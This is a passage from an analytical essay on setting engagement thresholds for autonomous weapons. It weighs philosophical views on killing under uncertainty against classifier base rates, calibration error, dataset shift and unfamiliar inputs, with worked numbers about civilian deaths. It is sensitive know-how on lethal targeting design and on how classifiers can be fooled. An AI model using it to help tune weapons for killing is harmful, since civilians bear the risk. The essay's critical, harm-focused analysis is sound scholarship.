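As the second figure shows, a high threshold is not automatically the humane choice, because missed targets may go on to kill soldiers and civilians. Considering only the deaths the weapon causes would leave these out. The choice of threshold also depends on how much weight soldiers' deaths should get. The philosopher Seth Lazar opens his book *Sparing Civilians* with the claim that killing civilians is worse than killing soldiers. Frowe (2018), in *Symposium on Seth Lazar’s Sparing Civilians*, describes this as a principle some philosophers have tried to erode. If Lazar is right, sparing a fighter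 who threatens a barracks is a less serious error than sparing one who threatens a school.

But given the first figure, the rocket should not be used as the standard case. The threshold should depend on how many people this particular man would kill, and for many fighters at many moments that number is small.

### Killing and letting die

At a threshold of 0.05, the weapon would attack a man who was 94% likely to be a civilian. Haque (2012) objects to this kind of result in *Killing in the Fog of War*, where he criticizes what he calls the Balancing Approach. This approach lets the required certainty vary with the balance of military and humanitarian considerations. He argues that it ignores the moral difference between killing and letting die, and would therefore allow soldiers to intentionally kill people who are almost certainly civilians.

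Raising *k* takes account of that difference, but it soon requires strange values. For the man with the rocket, τ returns to 0.95 only if a wrongful killing is as bad as letting 361 people die. Haque's minimum of reasonable belief avoids this problem because no military gain can lower it. Above that minimum, the required certainty still depends on how bad each error would be, with extra weight given to killing. Except in rare cases, Haque requires conclusive reason to believe that people who pose no immediate threat are combatants before they can be subject to targeted killing.

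A programmer could build both parts into a weapon by setting τ to the larger of a floor and *k*/(*k* + *n*). With a floor of 0.80 and *k* at 2, the threshold is about 0.98 for the man with the rations and 0.80 for the man with the rocket. Most of the moral disagreement is then about the floor, because it sets the threshold in the hard cases, while the formula sets it in the easy ones.

*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019), a reply to Haque, would replace his standard of reasonable belief with a preponderance of the evidence, which puts the minimum confidence just above 0.50. It also objects to giving killing extra weight above that minimum, arguing that this counts the same consideration twice. Even if it doesn't, the article argues, the extra weight should be small because combatants have special duties to one another. Lazar gives such duties a larger role in *Associative Duties and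 the Ethics of Killing in War*, arguing that what people owe their loved ones can help justify killing in war. These arguments are weaker for a drone, because it has no comrades to fail by holding fire, as a rifleman may. The officers who sent it do have comrades, but they may have other ways to protect them.

In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar also gives a reason to think that H is not constant. He holds that killing an innocent person is more wrongful the more likely it was, when the soldier acted, that the victim was innocent. Suppose a wrongful killing is twice as bad when the victim was almost certainly a civilian as when he almost certainly wasn't, and that the wrongness rises evenly in between. A threshold of 0.50 then increases to 0.59, but a threshold of 0.95 hardly changes, so his point matters mainly to people who defend a low τ.

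He doubts that the 50% mark deserves special weight, because the answer can depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. If a man is a fighter with probability 0.4, a baker with probability 0.3 and a driver with probability 0.3, then "fighter" is the most likely single description. This difficulty largely disappears in targeting, because bakers and drivers both count as civilians, so the probability that the man is a civilian is 0.6.

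### A weapon with no life to defend

A soldier who hesitates risks his own life as well as the lives of others. Suppose H is 19, the danger that a missed target poses to other people is 1, and the danger to the soldier is 3. B is then 4, and τ is 19/23, or about 0.83. If a drone replaces the soldier, the 3 disappears, apart from the price of the drone, and τ rises to 19/20, or 0.95. This higher threshold reflects the advantage that Schmitt and Thurnher saw in machines.

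Haque's rules on precautions also support a higher threshold. He requires soldiers to take as much risk as they need to reach the required certainty, and to take further precautions unless these would increase the risk to soldiers substantially more than they reduced the risk to civilians. A drone that flies lower to see what a man is carrying usually puts no soldier in danger, so its operators can seldom use that exception. But when a platoon is waiting for the drone to clear a road, the platoon's danger remains in B.

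Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue that some autonomous weapons would be morally permissible, and that the crucial question is whether such weapons redistribute risk fairly. If an army replaced its soldiers with drones but kept τ at 0.83, its own people would be safer but civilians would get none of the benefit. They would still be subject to a threshold that allowed for danger to soldiers, even though no soldier was in that danger any longer.

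### Two hundred attacks

Suppose a group of drones makes 200 attacks in a month, each on one person with a calibrated score of exactly 0.95. If every attack kills and everyone who is not a lawful target is a civilian, the expected number of civilian deaths is 200 × 0.05 = 10, even though every attack obeyed the rule. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 200 people were lawful targets is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500. Drones that share software may well make correlated errors, in which case some months could be much worse than others, though the average would still be ten deaths.

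At the 19-to-1 ratio behind the threshold, the 190 lawful targets count as a gain of 190 units and the ten civilians as a loss of 10 × 19 = 190 units. By the operators' own accounting, the month achieved nothing, because τ is the point at which expected gains and losses balance. A real campaign would include many scores above 0.95 and would do better, but the threshold guarantees only that each attack's expected gain is at least as large as its expected loss.

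Operators who want to limit such totals can write the rule in other forms.

| Form of the rule | What operators set | What remains unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum probability | τ for each person | The number of attacks, and so the number of civilian deaths |
| Cap on the share of civilians wrongly attacked | The largest fraction of the civilians examined whom the weapon may attack | The proportion of civilians among the people attacked |
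| Ceiling on wrongful engagements | The largest expected total for a mission or a campaign | The chance that any one person attacked is a civilian |

The cap on the share of civilians attacked follows a method that the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933 for detecting as many true cases as possible while keeping false alarms below a chosen rate. The method ranks cases by how many times likelier the evidence would be if the person were a lawful target than if he were not. The individual evidence multiplies the odds by this ratio, so the cap has much the same effect as the added requirement in the example of the evacuated street. A cap of 1% would have ruled out attacking everyone there, since that meant attacking 100% of the civilians.

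The cap fails in a crowded market. If the weapon examines 10,000 civilians and five lawful targets, a cap of 0.1% still permits ten wrongful engagements. Even if the weapon also finds all five lawful targets, two thirds of the people it attacks are civilians. A minimum probability would prevent most of those attacks. The cap's advantage is that nobody has to value H or B, though anyone choosing between 0.1% and 1% is probably comparing them anyway.

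With a ceiling of three expected wrongful engagements, the drones could attack 60 people scored at 0.95 or 300 scored at 0.99. But the ceiling alone would also allow an attack on a man scored at 0.40, which adds only 0.6 to the expected total. It also makes one person's safety depend on what happened to others. Once the drones had attacked 60 people scored at 0.95, they could not attack a 61st, even though they would have attacked an identical man the day before.

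A ceiling makes more sense as a test of the weapon than as a test of each attack. Simpson and Müller use the malaria drug mefloquine to explain why. If no more than one patient in 1,000 should suffer hallucinations from it, regulators have to look at everyone who took the drug to tell whether it is within that limit, because a single case does not show the rate.

The same is true of air strikes. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated more than 100 coalition strikes in northern Iraq in 2016 and 2017, according to an article on the legal site Just Security. They found that one strike in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Some of those civilians died because they were near a real target, so this is not a rate of mistaken identity. But nobody could have discovered the rate by examining a single strike.

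### A prohibition or a price

Under the formula, a large enough gain can outweigh a civilian's death. The ban on attacking civilians has no such exception, so τ may not be able to express it.

Huemer's *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) describes two problems with applying an absolute prohibition to uncertain cases. If the prohibition rules out any risk of a violation, H is in effect infinite and τ is 1. The weapon then never fires, and by the same reasoning courts could never punish anyone, because some defendants are innocent. If the prohibition applies only when a violation is certain, it hardly ever applies. The formula has this second problem when used alone. It never permits an attack on a man who is certainly a civilian, because *p*B is then zero, but it permits an attack on a man who is 99% likely to be one if B is more than 99 times H.

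The remaining possibility is a limit on risk. Suppose a weapon may never run more than a 5% risk of killing a civilian. Two attacks at 0.95 confidence are then each permissible, but together they carry a risk of 9.75%. Huemer finds it paradoxical that two acts could each be permissible, whether or not the other happens, when doing both is forbidden. Applying the limit to a whole series of acts does not help either. In his example, even a very cautious policy on convictions would exceed the limit over millions of trials.

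One reply is that the limit protects each person separately. Nobody in the 200 attacks faced more than a 5% risk of being attacked while a civilian, so nobody had a complaint under the rule. Huemer responds with a case in which a soldier can end a war in any of three ways, but no individual may face more than a 10% risk of wrongful death. This rule forbids shooting the enemy leader's brother, who is 10.1% likely to be innocent. Yet it allows the soldier to bomb a building whose 500 occupants are 10% likely to be innocent, and even to destroy one of ten cities chosen at random, since each inhabitant's risk is only 10%.

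This is a strong objection to the view that morality requires only a limit for each person. It is a weaker objection to the legal presumption, because other rules of war forbid destroying the city. But it confirms that a minimum probability for each person cannot control the total.

Huemer's own solution is to give the prohibition a large but finite weight and multiply that weight by the probability of breaking it. In targeting, this product is the term (1 − *p*)H. Lazar (2018) similarly concludes in *In dubious battle* that a threshold like "beyond a reasonable doubt" faces insurmountable obstacles as a rule for killing and that decision theory is more promising. His conclusion is a stronger objection to using one threshold for every case than to a τ that operators derive from the stakes.

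An absolute prohibition can also produce a threshold, without anyone assigning a finite value to a violation. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney imagines someone who has tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Keeping a promise counts as infinitely good and breaking one as infinitely bad. If he made no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. If there is at least a 50% chance that he promised, and only then, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of value, so he ought to paint.

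By analogy, a weapon should hold fire when the person is at least 50% likely to be a civilian. The analogy works only if sparing a civilian counts as infinitely good, which overstates the value of not attacking. The argument also doesn't rule out attacking someone who is 49% likely to be a civilian, so it supports only a low minimum standard of caution.

Tarsney also asks what could justify a sudden change from permissible to forbidden as a probability rises from 0.27 to 0.28. The change is easy to justify for a threshold set by weighing the two errors, because gains and losses are almost equal on either side of τ and a small error there does little harm. This reasoning doesn't justify a floor meant as a prohibition. Suppose a man appears to be aiming a rocket at a shelter with 20 people inside, and his score is 0.60. With *k* at 2, the formula sets τ at 2/22, or about 0.09, and the weapon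 attacks. With a floor of 0.90, it holds fire, and the expected number of deaths in the shelter is 12.

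## From a classifier's score to the probability that a person is a lawful target

To use the formula for τ, a weapon needs the probability that a particular person is a lawful target, but its classifier supplies a score, which is not itself that probability. Even a well-calibrated score matches the probability only where lawful targets are about as common as they were in the calibration data. This frequency, called the base rate, is the share of lawful targets among the people the sensor sees, before considering evidence about any one of them.

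### One classifier in two places

In an invented example, a classifier flags 95% of fighters and 2% of civilians. All of the fighters and none of the civilians are lawful targets.

A town has 1,000 people, of whom 20 are fighters. The classifier flags 95% of fighters and 2% of civilians, which is on average 19 fighters and 19.6 civilians. The probability that a flagged person is a fighter is therefore 19/(19 + 19.6), or 49%. On a front line where 950 of 1,000 people are fighters, the same classifier flags on average 902.5 fighters and one civilian, and the probability is 99.9%.

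The classifier's error rates are the same in both places. But civilians outnumber fighters 49 to 1 in the town, so 2% of the civilians is slightly more people than 95% of the fighters.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one step:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if he is a fighter ÷ chance if he is a civilian).

A flag multiplies the odds that a person is a lawful target by 0.95/0.02 = 47.5. In the town, the odds rise from 1:49 to 47.5:49, slightly worse than even. On the front line, they rise from 19:1 to 902.5:1.

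To reach a probability of 0.95 in the town, the evidence would have to multiply the odds by 19 × 49 = 931. Flags from two sensors with these error rates would multiply the odds by 47.5², or about 2,256, but only if the sensors' mistakes are independent. They are not independent if, for example, the same shovel looks like a rifle to both cameras.

### Correcting a score for a new base rate

Engineers often train a classifier on equal numbers of each class, even when one class is rare in reality. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker's *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002) gives a medical example. If half of the people in the training data have a disease, the classifier's scores for the disease will be too high for a population in which few people have it.

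If the new base rate is known, the correction is simple. Let *s* be the score, *t* the share of lawful targets in the training data and *b* their share in the place where the weapon operates. The corrected probability is

*p* = *s*(*b*/*t*) / [*s*(*b*/*t*) + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*)/(1 − *t*)].

For a score of 0.95 in the town, with *t* at 0.5, the numerator is 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.038. The denominator is that figure plus 0.05 × 1.96 = 0.098, which comes to 0.136. The probability that the person is a lawful target is 0.038/0.136, or 0.28.

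| Place | Base rate | Probability when the score is 0.95 | Score needed for a probability of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 2% | 0.28 | 0.999 |
| Market | 5% | 0.50 | 0.997 |
| Same mix as the training data | 50% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Front line | 95% | 0.997 | 0.50 |

A weapon that compares the raw score with τ therefore applies a different standard in each place. In the last row, the score of 0.50 means that the evidence about the man makes him neither more nor less likely to be a lawful target, so a weapon that used the corrected probability would attack him because of where he is. That probability is accurate, but only the added requirement of individual evidence, from the example of the evacuated street, would protect him.

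### Why nobody knows the base rate

Saerens and colleagues also show how to estimate an unknown base rate from the scores themselves. The software starts with the training share, corrects every score, and averages the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate. It repeats this until the estimate settles.

The method was tested on artificial data, using a neural network trained on 500 examples of each class. When the true share of one class was 10%, the average estimate was 14.7%, compared with 18.1% for an older method. On three medical data sets with a true share of 20%, the estimates ranged from 18.0% to 24.8%. Correcting the scores raised accuracy on the diabetes data from 67.4% to 76.3%.

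This gain is useful in medicine, but in a weapon an overestimate can kill someone. If a man scores 0.992 where 10% of people are lawful targets, his corrected probability is 0.93. If the correction uses the estimate of 14.7% instead, his probability is 0.955, and a weapon with τ at 0.95 would attack him. The estimates on the artificial data were too close to 50%, so the method overestimated the rarer class. The lowest share in the tests was 10%, five times the share of fighters in the town.

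The method also assumes that each class looks the same as it did in training. Saerens and Decaestecker (2022), in *The old EM algorithm for quantification learning*, write that the method grew out of work on classifying land cover in satellite images. An army fighting over a town can't survey its residents' loyalties the way a surveyor can usually visit a field to check what grows there.

People's behaviour changes too. Yasmin Afina notes in *Combat Code Compliance* (2024), a doctoral thesis at the University of Essex, that some tribes in Yemen and Saudi Arabia fire guns at weddings. Suppose all 20 fighters have left the town, and a wedding raises the share of civilians whom the classifier flags from 2% to 4%. It now flags about 40 people, all civilians. The older estimation method calculates the share of fighters, *b*, from the share of people flagged and the error rates measured in testing.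 Solving 0.04 = 0.95*b* + 0.02(1 − *b*) gives a *b* of about 2.2%, which wrongly implies that about 22 fighters remain.

*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* warns of this kind of failure in its abstract and proposes splitting each class into subclasses whose shares may change. This might help with wedding guests carrying rifles if the training data included them, but it would not help with a kind of civilian absent from that data.

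Past records are another possible source, but they reflect the judgements of whoever kept them. According to The Intercept's *American drone assassinations may violate international law, experts say* (2015), American forces in Afghanistan routinely recorded bystanders killed in drone strikes as enemies killed in action. An engineer who took a base rate from such records would set it too high, and using them as training labels would teach the classifier the same error. Honest recorders also disagree about who counts as a civilian. Every Casualty's *Developing combat status definitions* reports that one organisation counted off-duty soldiers as civilians, and that another counted members of armed groups as civilians if they were killed while going about their ordinary lives.

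The base rate also depends on which group the analyst puts a person in. Suppose the town's 20 fighters are all among its 250 men of fighting age, and 16 of the fighters are among the 40 people outdoors after curfew. If the classifier's error rates are the same in every group, the probability that a flagged man is a fighter is 49% when he is classed as a resident, 81% when he is classed as a man of fighting age, and 97% when he is classed as someone out after curfew. He would meet a threshold of 0.95 only if the analyst chose the narrowest group, even though the sensor had recorded nothing more about him.

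A headquarters would probably have to estimate the base rate before launch, since Sari expects autonomous weapons to have far less processing capacity on board than a headquarters has. The estimate may be out of date by the time the weapon arrives, because families may have returned or fighters may have moved on.

Saerens and colleagues mention a min-max rule that avoids estimating the base rate by preparing for the least favourable one. For a weapon, the result depends on how planners count losses. If they measure harm relative to holding fire, the least favourable base rate is zero, because every attack then hits a civilian, so the weapon should never attack. If they count missed fighters as losses and use the 19-to-1 cost ratio, engineers would adjust the cut-off until the share of fighters missed was 19 times the share of civilians flagged. With 19% missed and 1% flagged, the weapon would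 still attack about 16 fighters and 10 civilians in the town.

### Prior, threshold or default class

Engineers can build the presumption of civilian status into the prior, the base rate the software assumes, by starting with a low probability that any given person is a lawful target. They can build it into the threshold by requiring a high probability before an attack. Or they can make "civilian" the default class for anyone the software can't classify.

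The table shows the results of applying each design to the town, on the assumption that two of the flagged fighters and six of the flagged civilians look unlike anything in the training data.

| Design | Assumed base rate | Cut-off | Result in the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| No presumption | 50% | 0.50 | Attacks 19 fighters and 20 civilians |
| Threshold only | 50% | 0.95 | Attacks 19 fighters and 20 civilians |
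| Default class only | 50% | 0.50 | Attacks 17 fighters and 14 civilians |
| Prior only | 2% | 0.50 | Holds fire |
| Prior and threshold | 2% | 0.95 | Holds fire |

A high threshold alone makes no difference here, because software that assumes a base rate of 50% gives every flagged person a probability of 0.95/0.97, or about 0.98, which is above both cut-offs. Testing might not reveal that the assumed base rate is wrong. In a trial with 500 fighters and 500 civilians, the classifier would flag 475 fighters and 10 civilians, so 98% of the people it flagged would be fighters. The weapon's documents would list a threshold of 0.95 and the trial results would appear to confirm it, but the presumption would still have no effect in the town.

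Only the prior keeps the weapon from attacking the people it flags in the town, and the margin is small. A flagged person has a 0.49 probability of being a fighter, just below the cut-off. If there were 21 fighters instead of 20 and the prior were adjusted to match, the probability would be 0.505, and the weapon would attack everyone it flagged.

The presumption can also be counted twice, once in the assumed base rate and once in τ. Suppose engineers fix the assumed base rate of fighters at 2% everywhere as a precaution, and operators set τ at 0.95. On the front line, the software gives a flagged man a 49% probability of being a fighter when the true figure is 99.9%, so the weapon does not fire. The crew thinks τ is too strict and lowers it to 0.45. If the army later uses the weapon in the town with that setting, it attacks 19 fighters and 20 civilians.

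Two different organisations may also each apply the threshold. A contractor might train the classifier with 19 copies of every civilian example, as Elkan's formula requires for a threshold of 0.95, and the army might then set τ at 0.95. The odds needed for an attack would then be 19 × 19 = 361 to 1, a real threshold of about 0.997 that neither organisation's documents would show.

It is better to make the assumed base rate as accurate as possible and put the caution in the threshold and the default class, because testers can then check the software's probabilities against actual frequencies. Where the base rate is uncertain, operators could use the lowest plausible value, as long as they record this. If between 0.5% and 5% of the people in a market are lawful targets, the evidence must multiply the odds by 361 to meet the threshold at a base rate of 5%, and by 3,781 at 0.5%. The man with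 the launcher in the earlier example would meet the threshold only at 5%.

A prior can also reverse the presumption. In *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note for the British organisation Article 36, Maya Brehm discusses proposals to clear people from an area so that autonomous weapons can operate there. She warns that anyone found in such a danger zone may be expected to show that they are not a target. An operator who entered a base rate of 95% for the cleared area would produce this effect, because the software would start everyone there at a τ of 0.95, like the men in the evacuated street.

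### People who fit neither class

A two-class classifier divides a total score of 1 between "lawful target" and "civilian", even for someone who resembles neither. The law defines civilians by exclusion, but training images can show only some of them. If most of the images show shoppers, children and farmers with hand tools, the classifier learns to associate "civilian" with people who look like that, and it gives everyone else a lower "civilian" score and therefore a higher "lawful target" score.

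Parsa, in *Targeting in International Law*, argues that the military uniform sustained the legal categories of combatant and civilian. Civilians, however, have no comparable marker. The ICRC casebook notes that in many conflicts between unequal sides, the enemy has no combatants in the legal sense, so it would consist entirely of civilians if everyone but combatants counted as civilian.

A classifier is likely to misclassify several kinds of protected people. An army medic wears the same uniform as a rifleman. A journalist with a camera on his shoulder has much the same outline as a man with a launcher, and a farmer may carry a rifle to guard his animals. Only a gesture distinguishes a surrendering fighter from other fighters, and Afina points out that ways of surrendering vary from place to place. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* proposes using machine learning to recognise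 protected symbols. That could help a medic whose armband is visible, but most protected people wear no symbol.

Adding classes for medics, journalists and farmers would reduce some errors, but no list of classes can cover everyone else. Adding classes can also make "fighter" the top label for a man who is probably protected, as in the earlier example of the baker and the driver. The software therefore has to add up the scores for the protected classes before it compares anything with τ.

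Afina would limit target-recognition software to positively identifying lawful targets, in line with the law's definition of civilians, and would require the highest attainable confidence. She adds that engineers could then focus their testing on the features of targets. This is doubtful, because the 2% error rate in the town example can be measured only by testing on civilians, and half of the people flagged there are civilians.

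### Proxy features

A proxy feature is something a sensor can record that stands in for a fact it can't. Proxies for membership of an armed group, for example, might include a rifle, a route or a pattern of telephone calls. Afina describes Skynet, a US National Security Agency programme that used location and messaging logs to infer who might be a courier for al-Qaeda. Couriers are rare, so the base-rate problem is severe. If one telephone user in 100,000 were a courier, fewer than one in 2,000 of the people flagged by a classifier with the error rates above would be couriers.

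Afina argues that proxies are lawful in themselves and sometimes necessary, because direct evidence is scarce in war. They can also make a system harder to fool. If an enemy altered a hospital's emblem so that software no longer recognised it, traffic that looked like ambulances would still suggest a hospital. Brehm is more sceptical. She thinks the categories used for targeting do not match the legal ones closely enough, and that detecting a firearm would not be enough, even combined with data on clothing, gestures, height and location.

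Brehm is right that no set of such features amounts to direct participation in hostilities, but the features can still inform a probability estimate. Their weight depends on how much more common they are among lawful targets than among other people, which varies with local habits. Suppose 90% of fighters in the town carry rifles. If 30% of civilians do too, a rifle triples the odds that a man is a fighter, and the probability is about 6%. If only 1% of civilians carry them, the probability is about 65%. A classifier trained in a town where few civilians carry rifles would therefore greatly overestimate the probability that an armed man is a fighter in a town where many do.

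Combining proxies is also risky, because they may share a cause. Seven independent proxies that each triple the odds would multiply them by 3⁷ = 2,187, more than the 931 needed in the town. But if all seven follow from a man's living in a poor district near the fighting, together they raise the odds little more than one would, and the probability stays near 6%. An officer would still find it hard to argue with seven indicators that agree. Taylor Kate Woodcock argues in the University of Amsterdam's *AI in warfare is reshaping international law* (2026) that AI reproduces targeting mistakes systematically and in a way that is hard to contest.

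Human analysts made a similar mistake in 1991, when the United States bombed the Al-Amiriyyah shelter in Baghdad after taking it for a military command centre. Afina writes that the evidence included fences, aerial images and intercepted communications. Television pictures showed signs in Arabic and English marking the building as a shelter. She concludes that the attackers should have sought other kinds of sources, such as people on the ground.

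### Recognising that someone is unfamiliar

With open-set recognition, a classifier can label a person as belonging to none of the classes it has learned. One method represents each image as a long list of numbers and measures its distance from typical examples of each class. If the image is too far from all of them, the software labels it "unknown". An ordinary classifier has no "unknown" label and may even give an unfamiliar person a very high score for one of its classes.

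An autonomous weapon has to treat anyone it classifies as "unknown" as a civilian. A journalist whose equipment resembles nothing in the training data would then be treated as a civilian, whatever score a two-class system would have given him. This is close to the legal rule, because he would not have to look like a civilian to be protected.

As the default-class row in the table shows, this might spare six more civilians and two more fighters in the town than having no presumption, but 14 of the 31 people the weapon attacks would still be civilians. The armed farmer would probably be one of them, because a man with a rifle is familiar to the software. A surrendering fighter in uniform is familiar too, so the weapon needs a separate test for surrender.

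The distance limit is another threshold someone has to choose. A strict limit protects more unusual civilians but also spares fighters with new equipment, and an enemy who learned of the limit could dress to look unfamiliar. Engineers can test the limit by leaving some kinds of people out of the training data and seeing whether the software labels them "unknown", but they can do this only for kinds of people they have thought of.

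## What happens to the scores when conditions change

The calculations so far have assumed that a classifier makes errors in use at the rates engineers measured in testing. The scores can become inaccurate if the share of lawful targets changes, as it did in the town after its fighters left, or if a weapon that selects its own search area changes whom it scores. They can also become inaccurate if only people's appearance changes.

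### How engineers measure calibration

To check calibration, testers need people whose status they already know. They group these people into bins by score, for example everyone between 0.90 and 1, and compare the average score in each bin with the share of people in it who are lawful targets. A reliability diagram plots that share against the average score. The points lie on the diagonal if the classifier is calibrated and below it if the classifier is overconfident.

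The expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = sum over all bins of (*n*<sub>b</sub>/*N*) × |*f*<sub>b</sub> − *s*<sub>b</sub>|.

Here *n*<sub>b</sub> is the number of people in a bin, *N* is the number in the whole test, *f*<sub>b</sub> is the share of lawful targets in the bin and *s*<sub>b</sub> is the bin's average score. An ECE of 0 means that the average score equals the share of lawful targets in every bin.

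The ECE is an average, so it can be low even when the top scores, the only ones that lead to an attack, are badly wrong. Suppose testers score 10,000 people. The classifier is perfectly calibrated for 9,800 of them, who all score low. The other 200 score 0.95, but only 80% of them are lawful targets. The ECE is (200/10,000) × 0.15 = 0.003, or only 0.3%. A weapon with τ at 0.95 would attack those 200 people, 40 of whom are not lawful targets.

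*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) suggests using the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, for high-risk uses. In this example it is 0.15. It is a better warning, though the largest gap may be among people scored at 0.40, whom the weapon would spare anyway. The paper's experiments used 15 bins of equal width, so the top bin started at 0.933. With τ at 0.95, such a bin would mix people the weapon spares with people it attacks. The most useful figure is the share of lawful targets among everyone who scores τ or more, which is also simpler than either measure.

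Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) note in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that even a model that gives every case the overall average is perfectly calibrated. A low expected calibration error (ECE) would therefore not have revealed the problem with the classifier in the evacuated street.

### From 1 in 20 to 1 in 5

Suppose that in a summer test 1,000 people score 0.95, and 950 of them are lawful targets. The classifier partly relies on a bulky outline, which in summer usually means body armour. In winter civilians wear padded coats, and the number of them who score 0.95 rises from 50 to 238. The fighters look the same as before, so 950 of the 1,188 people who now score 0.95 are lawful targets, which is 80%.

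Wrongful attacks have risen from 1 in 20 to 1 in 5, although τ, the classifier and the base rate have not changed. For the drones that made 200 attacks in a month, the expected number of civilian deaths rises from 10 to 40. The threshold counts a wrongful attack as 19 times as bad as a correct one is good, so the month now brings a gain of 160 units and a loss of 760. Operators would still see 0.95 for each person, so they could discover the problem only by finding out who had been killed.

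A change in enemy tactics can also have the same effect on the percentage. Suppose it is summer again, and most of the fighters take off their armour and dress as farmers, so that only 200 of the 950 still score 0.95. The same 50 civilians also score 0.95, so 80% of the 250 people at that score are lawful targets. The weapon kills no more civilians than before, but it kills them for much less military gain because it no longer attacks the other 750 fighters.

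The commanders' response may matter more than the disguise. They might lower τ to recover the missed targets, or retrain the classifier on pictures of fighters in farm clothes. Either change would expose real farmers to more attacks. The law forbids fighters to feign civilian status to kill, injure or capture an enemy, but civilians keep their protection even when fighters break this rule by imitating them.

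### What the first experiments found

In the mid-2000s, neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues found that newer networks did not. The image and text classifiers they tested typically had an ECE between 4% and 10%. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, an older five-layer network had an ECE of 4.85%, while a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53% even though it labelled more photographs correctly.

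Their explanation starts with training, which adjusts a network to give the right label a high probability. Once the network labels nearly all the training examples correctly, it can still improve its result by becoming more confident, and a larger network has more capacity to do so. The extra confidence carries over to new examples, including the ones it gets wrong. In one of their training runs, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities became worse. They did not claim to have proved that network size causes overconfidence.

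They also found a correction that needs little computation, called temperature scaling. Engineers divide the network's raw outputs by one number, the temperature, which they choose using labelled examples kept back from training. For the 110-layer network, this reduced the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%.

With two classes, the raw output corresponds to the logarithm of the odds. A score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, whose logarithm is 2.94. If people with that score are lawful targets only 80% of the time, the true odds are 4 to 1, whose logarithm is 1.39. The temperature that corrects this is 2.94/1.39, or about 2.12. After the correction, a person needs an original score of about 0.998 to reach 0.95. So with two classes, temperature scaling has the same effect as raising the threshold on the original score. It doesn't change the order of the scores, so if a man in a padded coat scored higher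 than a man in body armour before the correction, he still does afterwards.

Guo and colleagues assumed that the data in deployment would resemble the data used for the correction. Ovadia and colleagues tested what happens when it does not. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of small photographs, and on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of larger ones. They distorted the test photographs with 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the distortions grew stronger.

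The table gives the ECE across the distorted versions. Dropout here means running the network many times with random parts switched off, and an ensemble is a set of separately trained networks whose scores are averaged.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, exceeded in a quarter of cases | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, exceeded in a quarter of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
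| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling still helped on the distorted photographs, but much less than on undistorted ones. On a set of advertising data, it raised the median expected calibration error from 9.7% to 11.3%.

Another of their tests more closely resembles an engagement threshold. They trained classifiers on genetic sequences from ten classes of bacteria, then mixed in sequences from 60 classes that were absent from training. Even the best method was right on less than 65% of the sequences it scored at 0.9 or more. That figure depends on how many unfamiliar sequences are in the mix, just as a weapon's accuracy in a town would depend on how many people there were unlike those in its training data.

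### High confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for a very common type of network, confidence rises as the input becomes stranger.

A ReLU network is built from units that output either zero or a value proportional to their input, so the whole network applies a linear function within each region of its input space. Multiplying an input by ever larger numbers eventually moves it into a region that extends to infinity, where it stays. Within that region the output for each class changes linearly, so the gap between the leading class and the others keeps growing. The final step of the network converts these outputs into probabilities, and the leading class's probability approaches 1. Temperature scaling cannot prevent this, because it divides the gap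 by a fixed number and the gap still grows.

The theorem needs inputs without an upper limit, but no pixel can be brighter than white, so the researchers also ran experiments on ordinary images. A network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs had an average confidence of 0.95 on similar photographs and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, for which it had no correct label. When the researchers searched for patterns of noise that would raise confidence, the confidence reached 1.00. An enemy might look for similar patterns, although putting one on a person's clothing is harder than changing the pixels of a file.

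The next test used confidence to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. With the cut-off set to accept 95% of the familiar photographs, the network also accepted 78% of the house numbers. Training the network to give noise low confidence scores reduced this to 12%. But for CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10 much more closely, the same method reduced the figure only from 71.5% to 71.1%.

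A later paper, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), adds an extra class to the network, similar to an "unknown" label, and proves that this class dominates as inputs move far away from the training data. This prevents the high confidence described by the theorem, but the proof doesn't cover a journalist in an unfamiliar jacket. Like the CIFAR-100 photographs, his image is close enough to the training data for the network to be confidently wrong about him.

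### Results from 2025 and 2026

Most of these experiments used artificial distortions. According to *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), findings about artificial shifts may not hold for realistic ones. The paper compares correction methods on realistic shifts across several kinds of imaging.

Some of the most relevant recent evidence comes from research on self-driving cars, whose software also has to find people in bad weather. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compares several detectors. One had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.438 in clear weather, which rose to 0.579 at night and stayed above 0.53 in every bad condition. This detector was already badly calibrated in clear weather, so its makers would have had warning. Detectors from the YOLO family, which are lightweight and process an image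 in one pass, kept a low calibration error throughout. Bad weather therefore doesn't always lead to poor calibration, and an army could choose its software partly on this basis.

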